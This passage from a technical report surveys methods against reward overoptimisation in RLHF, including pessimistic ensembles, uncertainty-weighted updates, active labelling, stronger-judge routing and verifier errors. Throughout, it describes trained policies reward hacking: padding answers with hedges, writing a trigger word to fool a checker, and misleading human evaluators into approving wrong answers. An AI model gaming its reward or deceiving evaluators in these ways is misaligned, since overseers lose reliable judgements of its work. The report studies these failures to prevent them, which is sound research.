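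The β in this formula limits the adversary, while the β of the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity but acknowledge that they can differ. The choice matters greatly in practice. In one of their PPO experiments, Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1, which corresponds to an adversary β of 5, and a KL penalty of 0.01. Lowering the adversary's β to 0.01 to match the KL penalty would have raised λ to 50.

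The case for pessimism is practical, because optimisation selects for overrated answers. The mathematics alone does not justify it. Hahami and colleagues also start from a Bayesian argument with no adversary and arrive at β log E[exp(r/β)], which raises the reward of uncertain answers. At β = 1, this formula gives the disputed answer a reward of 4.78.

### The 2023 ensemble experiments

Coste and colleagues ran the main early test of both rules in 2023. Their models were very small by current standards, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. They used the gold-model design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote two answers to each of about 46,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. In a second version of the dataset, they made 25% of the labels wrong to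 imitate human disagreement. They then trained ensembles of five smaller reward models, most of them with 44 million parameters.

In best-of-n, true quality did not decline under either pessimistic rule, even with noisy labels, though it did decline with those labels under plain averaging. The ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result for a single reward model. These figures cover all three rules, including plain averaging, so much of the gain probably came simply from using several models.

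With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no noticeable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and the resulting policy was clearly worse. The smaller penalty was probably enough with the ensemble because the KL penalty discourages any large change in the policy, while the ensemble penalty discourages changes towards answers on which the models disagree.

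Measurements of disagreement between the reward models support this explanation. On noisy labels, the variance between the models grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy trained on their average score, but grew by only about 20% with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the average was moving towards answers that some models overrated.

Coste and colleagues concluded that pessimism "practically eliminates overoptimization", but later work is less encouraging. *Helping or Herding?* found exploits that every member of an ensemble rewarded. Hahami and colleagues cite it as evidence that taking the minimum reward can do worse than taking the mean when an ensemble is small or its members are too alike. In Afrin and Shihab's test on school mathematics, no rule clearly beat the plain average. Coste and colleagues' 2023 design favoured ensembles because one gold model supplied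 the labels and the added errors were random, so the data had none of the mistakes that most human labellers share.

Other researchers have extended pessimism beyond ensembles of separate reward models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several models with DPO and scores each answer by the lowest of their implicit rewards. With a KL penalty, the best policy for that reward gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, apart from an adjustment for the models' different zero points. Because the policy has this simple form, the method needs no reinforcement learning.

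*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a method that needs only one reward model. The method compares the reward model's internal representation of a new answer with its representations of answers from the supervised model that training started from. It lowers the new answer's reward if that answer differs in a direction in which the supervised model's answers hardly varied.

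### Shrinking the update

A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and make training respond less to uncertain scores. Pan and colleagues' uncertainty-aware reward modelling method (UARM) does this by modifying group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer.

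UARM treats the width of an answer's prediction interval as a measure of noise in its score. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores to estimate S, the variance due to real differences in quality. If answer i has noise variance Nᵢ, its advantage becomes

S / (S + Nᵢ) × (rᵢ − average) / √S

The fraction S/(S + Nᵢ) is close to 1 for a reliable score and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

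In Pan and colleagues' earlier example, the concise answer scored 8 and the long one scored 20. Ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of −0.15 and +1.66. If the noise has a standard deviation of 12 for the long answer and 1 for the others, UARM reduces the long answer's advantage to about +0.20. But it also changes the concise answer's advantage to −0.33, so training discourages that answer about twice as strongly as before. The unreliable score of 20 still counts fully towards the average of 9, which leaves the concise answer below average.

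The method also shrinks the advantage towards zero in both directions, so an uncertain answer with a low score gets a milder penalty than it otherwise would. It is therefore not pessimistic in the same sense as a variance penalty. Pan and colleagues say in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but their experiments test only how well it predicts ratings, and they leave wider tests of policy training to future work.

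### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

An ensemble adds pessimism after the reward models have finished training. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build it into a single model instead. (This is a different Xu from the one behind FA-DPO.) Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimise

(average score of its own best-of-n choices) − (average score of reference answers) + w × (loss on the preference pairs)

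At each step, the current reward model scores 64 sampled answers. Training then lowers the score of the top-scoring answer relative to that of an ordinary one, while the last term, with weight w, keeps the model consistent with the labels.

The method lowers scores mainly where the labels do not support them. If gibberish gets a high score but appears in no preference pair, the method can lower that score without increasing the loss on the labels. Lowering the score of an answer that most labels favour does increase the loss, even if most labellers were wrong to choose it. This makes the method less likely to lower the score of answer B, which is polished but wrong.

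Xu and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter policies to summarise Reddit posts. A language model judged the results against human-written summaries.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model produced a nearly useless policy, while the pessimistic one produced the best policy in the table. This is strong evidence that the fine-tuning removed high scores that PPO would otherwise have exploited. The evidence for a practical advantage is weak, because an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did almost as well, at 40.2%. PET helped more in best-of-64 sampling, where it raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PET scored 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for DPO.

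According to the supporting theorem, the policy chosen with PET does about as well as any other best-of-n policy that the dataset covers, provided the network can represent the true reward.

### An imitation term as hidden pessimism

Developers sometimes add an ordinary imitation loss to DPO so that the policy also learns to reproduce the chosen answers. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, show that this addition has a pessimistic interpretation. They look for the policy that does best against an adversary who picks the reward function. The adversary tries to make the policy score badly compared with a set of baseline answers, but must choose a reward that fits the preference labels.

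Under some conditions, it does not matter whether the policy or the adversary moves first. For any reward r, the best policy under a KL penalty achieves a value of β log Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum from the exact solution in the first part of the report. Subtracting the reward of a baseline answer y₀ and using DPO's formula for r gives

β log Z(x) − r(x, y₀) = −β log(π(y₀|x) / π₀(y₀|x))

Making this small means making the baseline answer more likely. If the baseline answers are the chosen ones in the dataset, the full loss is

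loss = DPO loss − ηβ · log π(chosen|x)

where η sets the strength of the adversary. Liu and colleagues call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO).

In the earlier example, DPO could not distinguish a sensible policy from one that writes gibberish 99% of the time. With the extra term, the loss favours the sensible policy, because its average −log π(chosen) is 0.33, compared with 4.93 for the other.

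The imitation term also reinforces label errors. When a labeller wrongly chooses B, the term makes B more likely, and unlike the DPO update, its effect does not weaken once the margin is large. Liu and colleagues gave the term a small weight, η = 0.005.

In tests on two models of about 7 billion parameters, RPO kept the probability of the chosen answers notably higher than DPO did, as intended. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's in 56% of comparisons for one model and 54% for the other. With only 150 comparisons per model, the standard error is about four points, so both results could be due to chance. On AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, RPO scored 23.3% to DPO's 21.2% for one model and 15.5% to 15.4% for the other.

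Xu and colleagues later compared the methods and found the opposite, with DPO ahead of RPO. On Reddit summaries, DPO won 38.8% of comparisons with human-written text and RPO won 34.0%. On film reviews, DPO led by 95.0% to 93.5%. The theory explains why an imitation term can help, but the experiments do not show that it reliably does.

### Ignoring small differences between scores

Some reward differences are too small to train on. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". One popular model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles that year. It gave Jack Sock, who did not win one, −18.8. Training on these scores would teach the policy to name Djokovic, which is harmless here, but the same sensitivity can reward a stylistic habit.

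The method replaces the scores with a few reward levels. It runs the reward model four times with dropout to estimate each score's standard deviation, then calculates the probability that two answers' true scores differ by less than a threshold Δ. It groups answers together if that probability is above a second threshold for every pair in the group. All the answers in a group get the same whole-number reward, and the groups' rewards follow the order of their average scores.

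On the questions in RewardBench 2 with several right answers, grouping made one reward model treat equally good answers as equal 52.5% of the time, up from 42.4%. Its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones fell only from 99.2% to 97.4%. Another model treated equally good answers as equal 78.5% of the time, up from 41.4%, but its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones fell much further, from 97.0% to 82.6%.

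To test whether grouping reduces reward hacking, the researchers trained reward models on preference pairs. In 80% of the pairs, only the preferred answer followed the instructions. In the other 20%, the answers were equally correct and the preferred one used more hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores first improved, then filled its answers with hedges and followed instructions less well. A policy trained on the grouped scores increased its hedging less and kept following instructions.

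They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with four existing reward models, on three tasks and at two strengths of KL penalty. Grouping improved 10 of the 24 results by more than one standard deviation, and the researchers report no significant losses. But with only three runs per setting, this test can miss large failures. In one setting, the average score on a mathematics test fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because a single run went wrong. This drop did not count as significant because the three runs varied so widely.

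The uncertainty estimate may contribute little to these gains, which probably come mostly from ignoring score differences smaller than Δ. Viswanathan and colleagues grouped two answers only if the estimated probability was at least 0.6. Answers whose scores differ by more than Δ can never reach that threshold, and for closer scores a larger standard deviation lowers the probability. Greater uncertainty can therefore only keep answers apart, whereas a cautious method should group them more readily when it is less certain. The researchers also found that more dropout runs did not improve performance.

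Grouping made training take about 15% longer, and the researchers warn that it may slow learning. When all the sampled answers fall into one group, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

### What pessimism costs

Reward models tend to disagree about answers unlike their training data, and some of those answers are excellent. Suppose four of the five models give an excellent, original answer 3, and the fifth correctly scores it higher, at 13. The mean is 5 and the variance is 20, so the penalty at λ = 0.5 lowers the reward to −5. The answer now ranks far below the agreed answer, which all five models scored 3, even though no model gave it less than 3. The minimum gives it 3 and the full formula at β = 1 gives 3.22, so the variance penalty is the only one of these rules that lowers an answer's reward because one model scored it higher.

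A KL penalty has a similar drawback, because it discourages departures from the reference model whether or not they improve the answer. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained on the pessimistic reward without a KL penalty ended with a divergence of 114 and won 40.8% of comparisons. Adding the penalty held the divergence to 11.6 and reduced the win rate to 36.0%. Good policies evidently existed far from the reference model, and combining the penalty with a pessimistic reward ruled them out. Coste and colleagues, by contrast, got their best PPO results by combining an ensemble with a small KL penalty. The right amount of pessimism depends on how many errors remain in the reward, which developers can learn only by checking the trained policy against better judgements.

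### When caution in one stage may harm the next

Developers may train a policy cautiously on a fixed dataset and then optimise it further against a reward model. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a cautiously trained policy is more likely to exploit reward errors during this second stage. In theory, it should be less likely to do so because it starts close to familiar answers.

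Researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback using DPO with β set to 0.31, 1.00 or 2.38. A higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. They then trained each policy further on GSM8K school mathematics problems, using the average of three small reward models as the reward, and measured true performance by the share of correct answers. To measure hacking, they divided both reward and accuracy by their starting values and added up the amounts by which the scaled reward exceeded the scaled accuracy. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 respectively, so the policy trained with the highest β showed the most hacking.

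Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β makes the policy's answers less varied, so further training has fewer ways to improve them and exploits the reward models' disagreement sooner. Their measurements give this explanation little support. The three policies gave almost equally varied answers after DPO, although disagreement between the reward models did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09. The proof in the paper's appendix contradicts the explanation, because it implies that variety increases with β.

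The main result is also fragile. The totals leave out the periods when scaled reward was below scaled accuracy, which is the reverse of reward hacking, and those periods made up most of the training. For the least cautious policy, the gap fell to about −3 million, probably because its starting reward was close to zero and dividing by it inflated every later change. Three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and the researchers report no repeated runs. The reward models were trained on general chat data and may have been unreliable at scoring mathematics.

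The second stage of training had its own KL penalty, which increased with β, so the three policies differed in more than their starting points. The results cast doubt on the assumption that a cautiously trained policy is a safer starting point for more optimisation, but they do not count against the minimum or variance rules, because none of the policies used an uncertainty penalty. A better test would keep the second KL penalty fixed and repeat each run with several random seeds.

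## Getting better judgements where the reward is doubtful

A penalty for uncertainty lowers the reward of an unfamiliar answer whether the answer is good or bad. A developer can instead find out which it is by getting a judgement from a person, a stronger AI model or an automatic check. These judgements take time and money, so the developer has to choose which answers to have judged.

### Choosing which pairs to label

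In active learning, a model's current predictions determine which examples get labelled next. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, built a system that repeats five steps for each batch of prompts:

1. Thirty open-weight language models write candidate answers to each prompt.
2. An ensemble of small heads gives every answer a score and an uncertainty.
3. A selection rule picks two of the answers.
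4. A judge decides which of the two is better.
5. The reward model trains on all the labels collected so far.

The rule for selecting which pair of answers to compare matters most. Suppose a prompt has a good answer with a score of 2 ± 0.5, a bad one with −2 ± 0.5, and two middling ones with 0 ± 1 each. A rule based on the greatest uncertainty selects the two middling answers, because the chance that one beats the other could be anywhere from 12% to 88%. A rule called DeltaUCB selects the pair with the highest plausible chance that one answer beats the other. Here that is the good answer and the bad one, with a range of 95% to 99%.

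Melikidze and colleagues found that DeltaUCB and a similar rule produced better training data than rules designed to reduce uncertainty or find the best answer. The resulting datasets matched or beat earlier ones with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. However, a large language model supplied all the labels, so the experiment does not show that human labels would allow the same reduction in data.

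*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* takes the opposite view, that nearly tied pairs are the most informative. The Bradley-Terry model supports this, because the information one label gives about the margin is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that people choose A. That is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 when p is 0.9. But the basic model leaves out that people make the most labelling mistakes on close pairs, which may be why clear contrasts worked better in practice.

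Selecting close pairs also wastes labels when people's preferences differ, because one more label on an evenly split pair gives the reward model almost no new information. A label is more useful when the average prediction is 50% only because half the models in an ensemble predict 90% and half predict 10%. A single label then makes one group nine times as credible as the other, and the variance between the predictions, weighted by credibility, falls from 0.16 to 0.06.

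*CoAct* (2026) describes a common rule that selects the pairs whose predicted preference is least certain. This rule uses only the predicted probability, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. A rule based on disagreement between models can distinguish them in principle, though Gleave and Irving found that it did no better than random selection.

### Labelling the current policy's answers

New labels help most when they cover the answers that training is now producing. Suppose the reward model overrates a trick that appears in one of every 10,000 answers from the original policy. A sample of 1,000 of those answers has only about a 10% chance of containing the trick. If training has raised the trick's frequency to 30%, a sample of 100 current answers contains about 30 examples.

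Timing also matters, because a comparison reveals the value of the trick most directly when only one of the two answers uses it. If the policy uses the trick in 30% of its answers, 42% of random pairs meet this condition, but at 99% only 2% do. A developer who waits until the policy has fully adopted the trick should therefore compare its answers with those of an earlier version.

Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection did not beat random selection in their experiments because the answers were fresh. If every candidate pair already comes from the current policy, a random sample covers the answers that matter, and a selection rule adds little. The result held even when GPT-5 models supplied the labels.

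The quality of fresh labels depends on the judge who gives them. When Oh and colleagues used a small DeBERTa reward model as the judge, policies often won more than 90% of the comparisons it scored, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 percentage points. Human judges can fail in the same way. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved more wrong answers after the model was trained than before, so their labels on the new answers would have rewarded the model for misleading them.

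### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A reasoning model usually judges answers better than a reward model does, but it is too slow to judge every pair during training. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, therefore used one only for doubtful pairs. (This Xu is neither the one behind FA-DPO nor the one behind PET.)

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model is trained to read two answers together and predict the margin between them. It also estimates epistemic uncertainty, which grows as a pair becomes less like the training data. If this uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Routing ignores aleatoric uncertainty, which reflects real differences of opinion that a better judge cannot remove.

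The table shows accuracy on RewardBench. For comparison, the researchers also sent the same number of pairs to the judge at random.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, chosen by uncertainty | Accuracy, chosen at random | Time, chosen by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 seconds |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 seconds |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 seconds |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 seconds |
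| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 seconds |

The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, so comparing the two methods on equal numbers of pairs favours routing by uncertainty. Routing by uncertainty also did better when both methods had the same amount of time, reaching 90.6% in about 540 seconds, compared with 89.1% for random routing.

On RM-Bench, which contains more subtle errors, sending 44% of pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%. Using the judge for every pair gave 88.1%. The difference was larger on the benchmark's hardest pairs, in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style. The combined system scored 65.3% on these pairs and the judge alone scored 78.9%. The reward model must have been confident in many of its mistakes on them, so those pairs were never sent to the judge.

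Xu and colleagues then used the system to train a Llama policy on about 20,000 prompts. With 18% of pairs sent to the judge, the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard was 29.8%, compared with 28.1% without the judge and 28.5% with random routing. The gain is small and could be due to chance. In another run, sending a random 6% of pairs to the judge lowered the win rate to 26.5%, although the judge should have been more accurate than the reward model on those pairs.

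Converting verdicts into rewards may also limit the benefit. When the judge prefers A, the system assigns A a probability close to 1. A probability of 0.99 corresponds to a margin of 4.6, but careful people in the running example would choose A only 90% of the time, a margin of 2.20. Training therefore responds too strongly to some routed pairs. An AI judge can also have its own biases, such as the lean towards crowd workers' labels that Jha measured.

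### Dividing the labels between people and AI

People can act as the stronger judge while an AI model labels the easier pairs. In *RLTHF*, GPT-4o labels every pair and a reward model learns from those labels. The system then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label.

The method ranks pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's labels, and keeps the labels at the top. At the very bottom, where the reward model strongly contradicts GPT-4o, it reverses the labels automatically. People label the pairs just above that region, where GPT-4o is often wrong but the reward model cannot reliably correct it. The method then trains a new reward model on the human labels and the most trustworthy AI labels, and repeats the process.

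On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Choosing the pairs this way gave about 16 times as much improvement per label on HH-RLHF as choosing them at random, and about 5 times as much on the summaries.

A few human corrections have little effect if many similar mistakes remain in the data, so the system also has to give the human labels enough weight. In a smaller test on HH-RLHF, accuracy reached 87.7% after five rounds when each human label counted four times and the system left out doubtful AI labels. Without those two measures it reached 75.8%, barely above the 75.7% with no human labels.

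Policies trained with DPO on the resulting labels did well too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with those of the model before preference training:

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

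The accuracy figures probably make the task look easier than it is. If about a quarter of HH-RLHF's original labels are wrong, even a perfect reward model would match only about 75% of them, so a score of 89.6% suggests the test used corrected labels. If a reward model helped make those corrections, those labels would be easier for another reward model to predict.

The procedure cannot find mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o always prefers polished answers, the reward model learns the same preference and those pairs rise to the top of the ranking, where people check fewer than 0.1% of pairs. Worse, the occasional pair correctly labelled in favour of a plain answer would sink to the bottom, where the system might reverse its label.

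Checking a random sample of the confident pairs would help reveal errors among them. If 3% are wrong, a careful judge who examines 100 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Pan and colleagues mention expert audits and repeated annotation as practical ways to get the trusted labels that their CleanRM method requires.

### Curating 26 million pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, combined human and AI labelling on a much larger scale. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and selected 26 million to train eight reward models. (This Liu wrote neither the RLHF survey nor the paper on RPO.)

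The first stage had eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. Language models described each pair, including how objective the choice was and what a good answer should contain. People then labelled some of the pairs using these descriptions, search engines and AI tools, but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers tested their current reward model on these human labels and looked for new pairs similar to the ones it got wrong or predicted with low confidence. They retrieved up to eight pairs for each mistake, and four for a correct prediction made with 60% confidence. Language models labelled the new pairs after being shown similar ones that people had already labelled.

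The second stage involved no people. The researchers trained a separate reward model only on the human-verified labels. One filter kept a pair only if its existing label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the AI judges. They also tried reversing the labels on rejected pairs.

Fewer than 20 people did the human labelling. Together they produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each.

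The researchers tested the value of curation on an earlier collection of 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial data brought no improvement. If the labels had contained only random errors, that much extra data should have helped, so the pairs were probably redundant or shared the same biases. By contrast, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on only about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

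The next table gives average benchmark scores after the eight rounds of the first stage. The initial reward model scored about 70.

| Treatment of the added pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI only | 74.2 |
| Filtered by AI only, with rejected labels reversed | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, with rejected labels reversed | 83.0 |

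Most of the improvement came from human guidance, but people needed good information to provide it. In a separate test, labellers who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. Written descriptions of each pair raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure with search and AI tools raised it to 74.2. The same people labelled a different set of pairs under each condition, and reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before relabelling. The 0.4-point gain from unaided human judgement may therefore reflect only differences between the sets.

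Curation also reduced the reward model's bias towards style, which uncertainty estimates often miss. On RM-Bench's hardest pairs, where style favours the wrong answer, the new 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model scored 86.5%, compared with 49.3% for its predecessor. Llama policies trained with the new model also did better, averaging 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 31.6 for those trained with the predecessor.

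The method does little to address real disagreement. Labellers prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out minority preferences. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs can look more accurate partly because the hardest questions about what people want are missing.

### Whether automatic checks avoid the problem

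Automatic checks replace the labeller's opinion with a test, such as whether a program runs correctly. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in such checks, which they call verifiers. A verifier can err by rewarding a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejecting a correct one (a false negative).

If false positives occur at rate FP and false negatives at rate FN, a correct answer earns the reward with probability 1 − FN and a wrong one with probability FP. The difference is

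J = 1 − FP − FN

When the false positive and false negative rates both equal ε, J is 1 − 2ε, the same factor by which random flips weaken preference labels. In one study of MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, so J was 0.90. A language model checking the same task had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, so J was 0.50.

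Random errors mostly slow training down as long as J is positive. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the errors. However, a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%.

Errors that a policy can trigger deliberately are much more dangerous. In one experiment, a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the policy's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. If honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, training favours writing the word because that earns the reward every time. If the word worked only half the time, honest attempts would earn more. Gupta and Joshi report that a trigger that worked half the time was indeed not exploited.

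An error rate measured before training can therefore be misleading. The checker looks accurate while the policy rarely writes "python", but it makes more errors once training makes the word more common. The policy cannot exploit random errors in this way, because nothing in its answers makes them more likely.

In one study, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These figures are not general thresholds, because accuracy depends on the test and does not measure whether a policy can exploit the remaining errors. In other studies, a far more accurate checker improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points, and a judge using checklists produced better policies than reward models that scored higher on RewardBench.

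Occasional access to a perfect judge may not be enough to stop an exploit. In one experiment, training had to use correct rewards on every second step to prevent collapse, and the policy still produced the trigger that fooled the judge. Retraining a judge on known triggers worked better, cutting the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and preventing all the collapses they had caused. A new search still found triggers that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time, so a developer would have to repeat the process.

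Targeted labels can help here as well. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) brings active learning into this kind of training by obtaining labels while the policy learns. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the policy's own majority answer served as the answer key. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Careful selection did better in this study than Oh and colleagues found with preference pairs, perhaps because a wrong majority answer keeps reinforcing itself until someone corrects it.

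For open-ended tasks, someone has to write the criteria, which again means deciding what people want. In a study of medical answers, a weak judge increasingly gave credit for criteria that the answers did not meet. The share of newly awarded credit that was wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend, but judges who did not use the criteria still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge applied the criteria more accurately, but the criteria described a good answer poorly.
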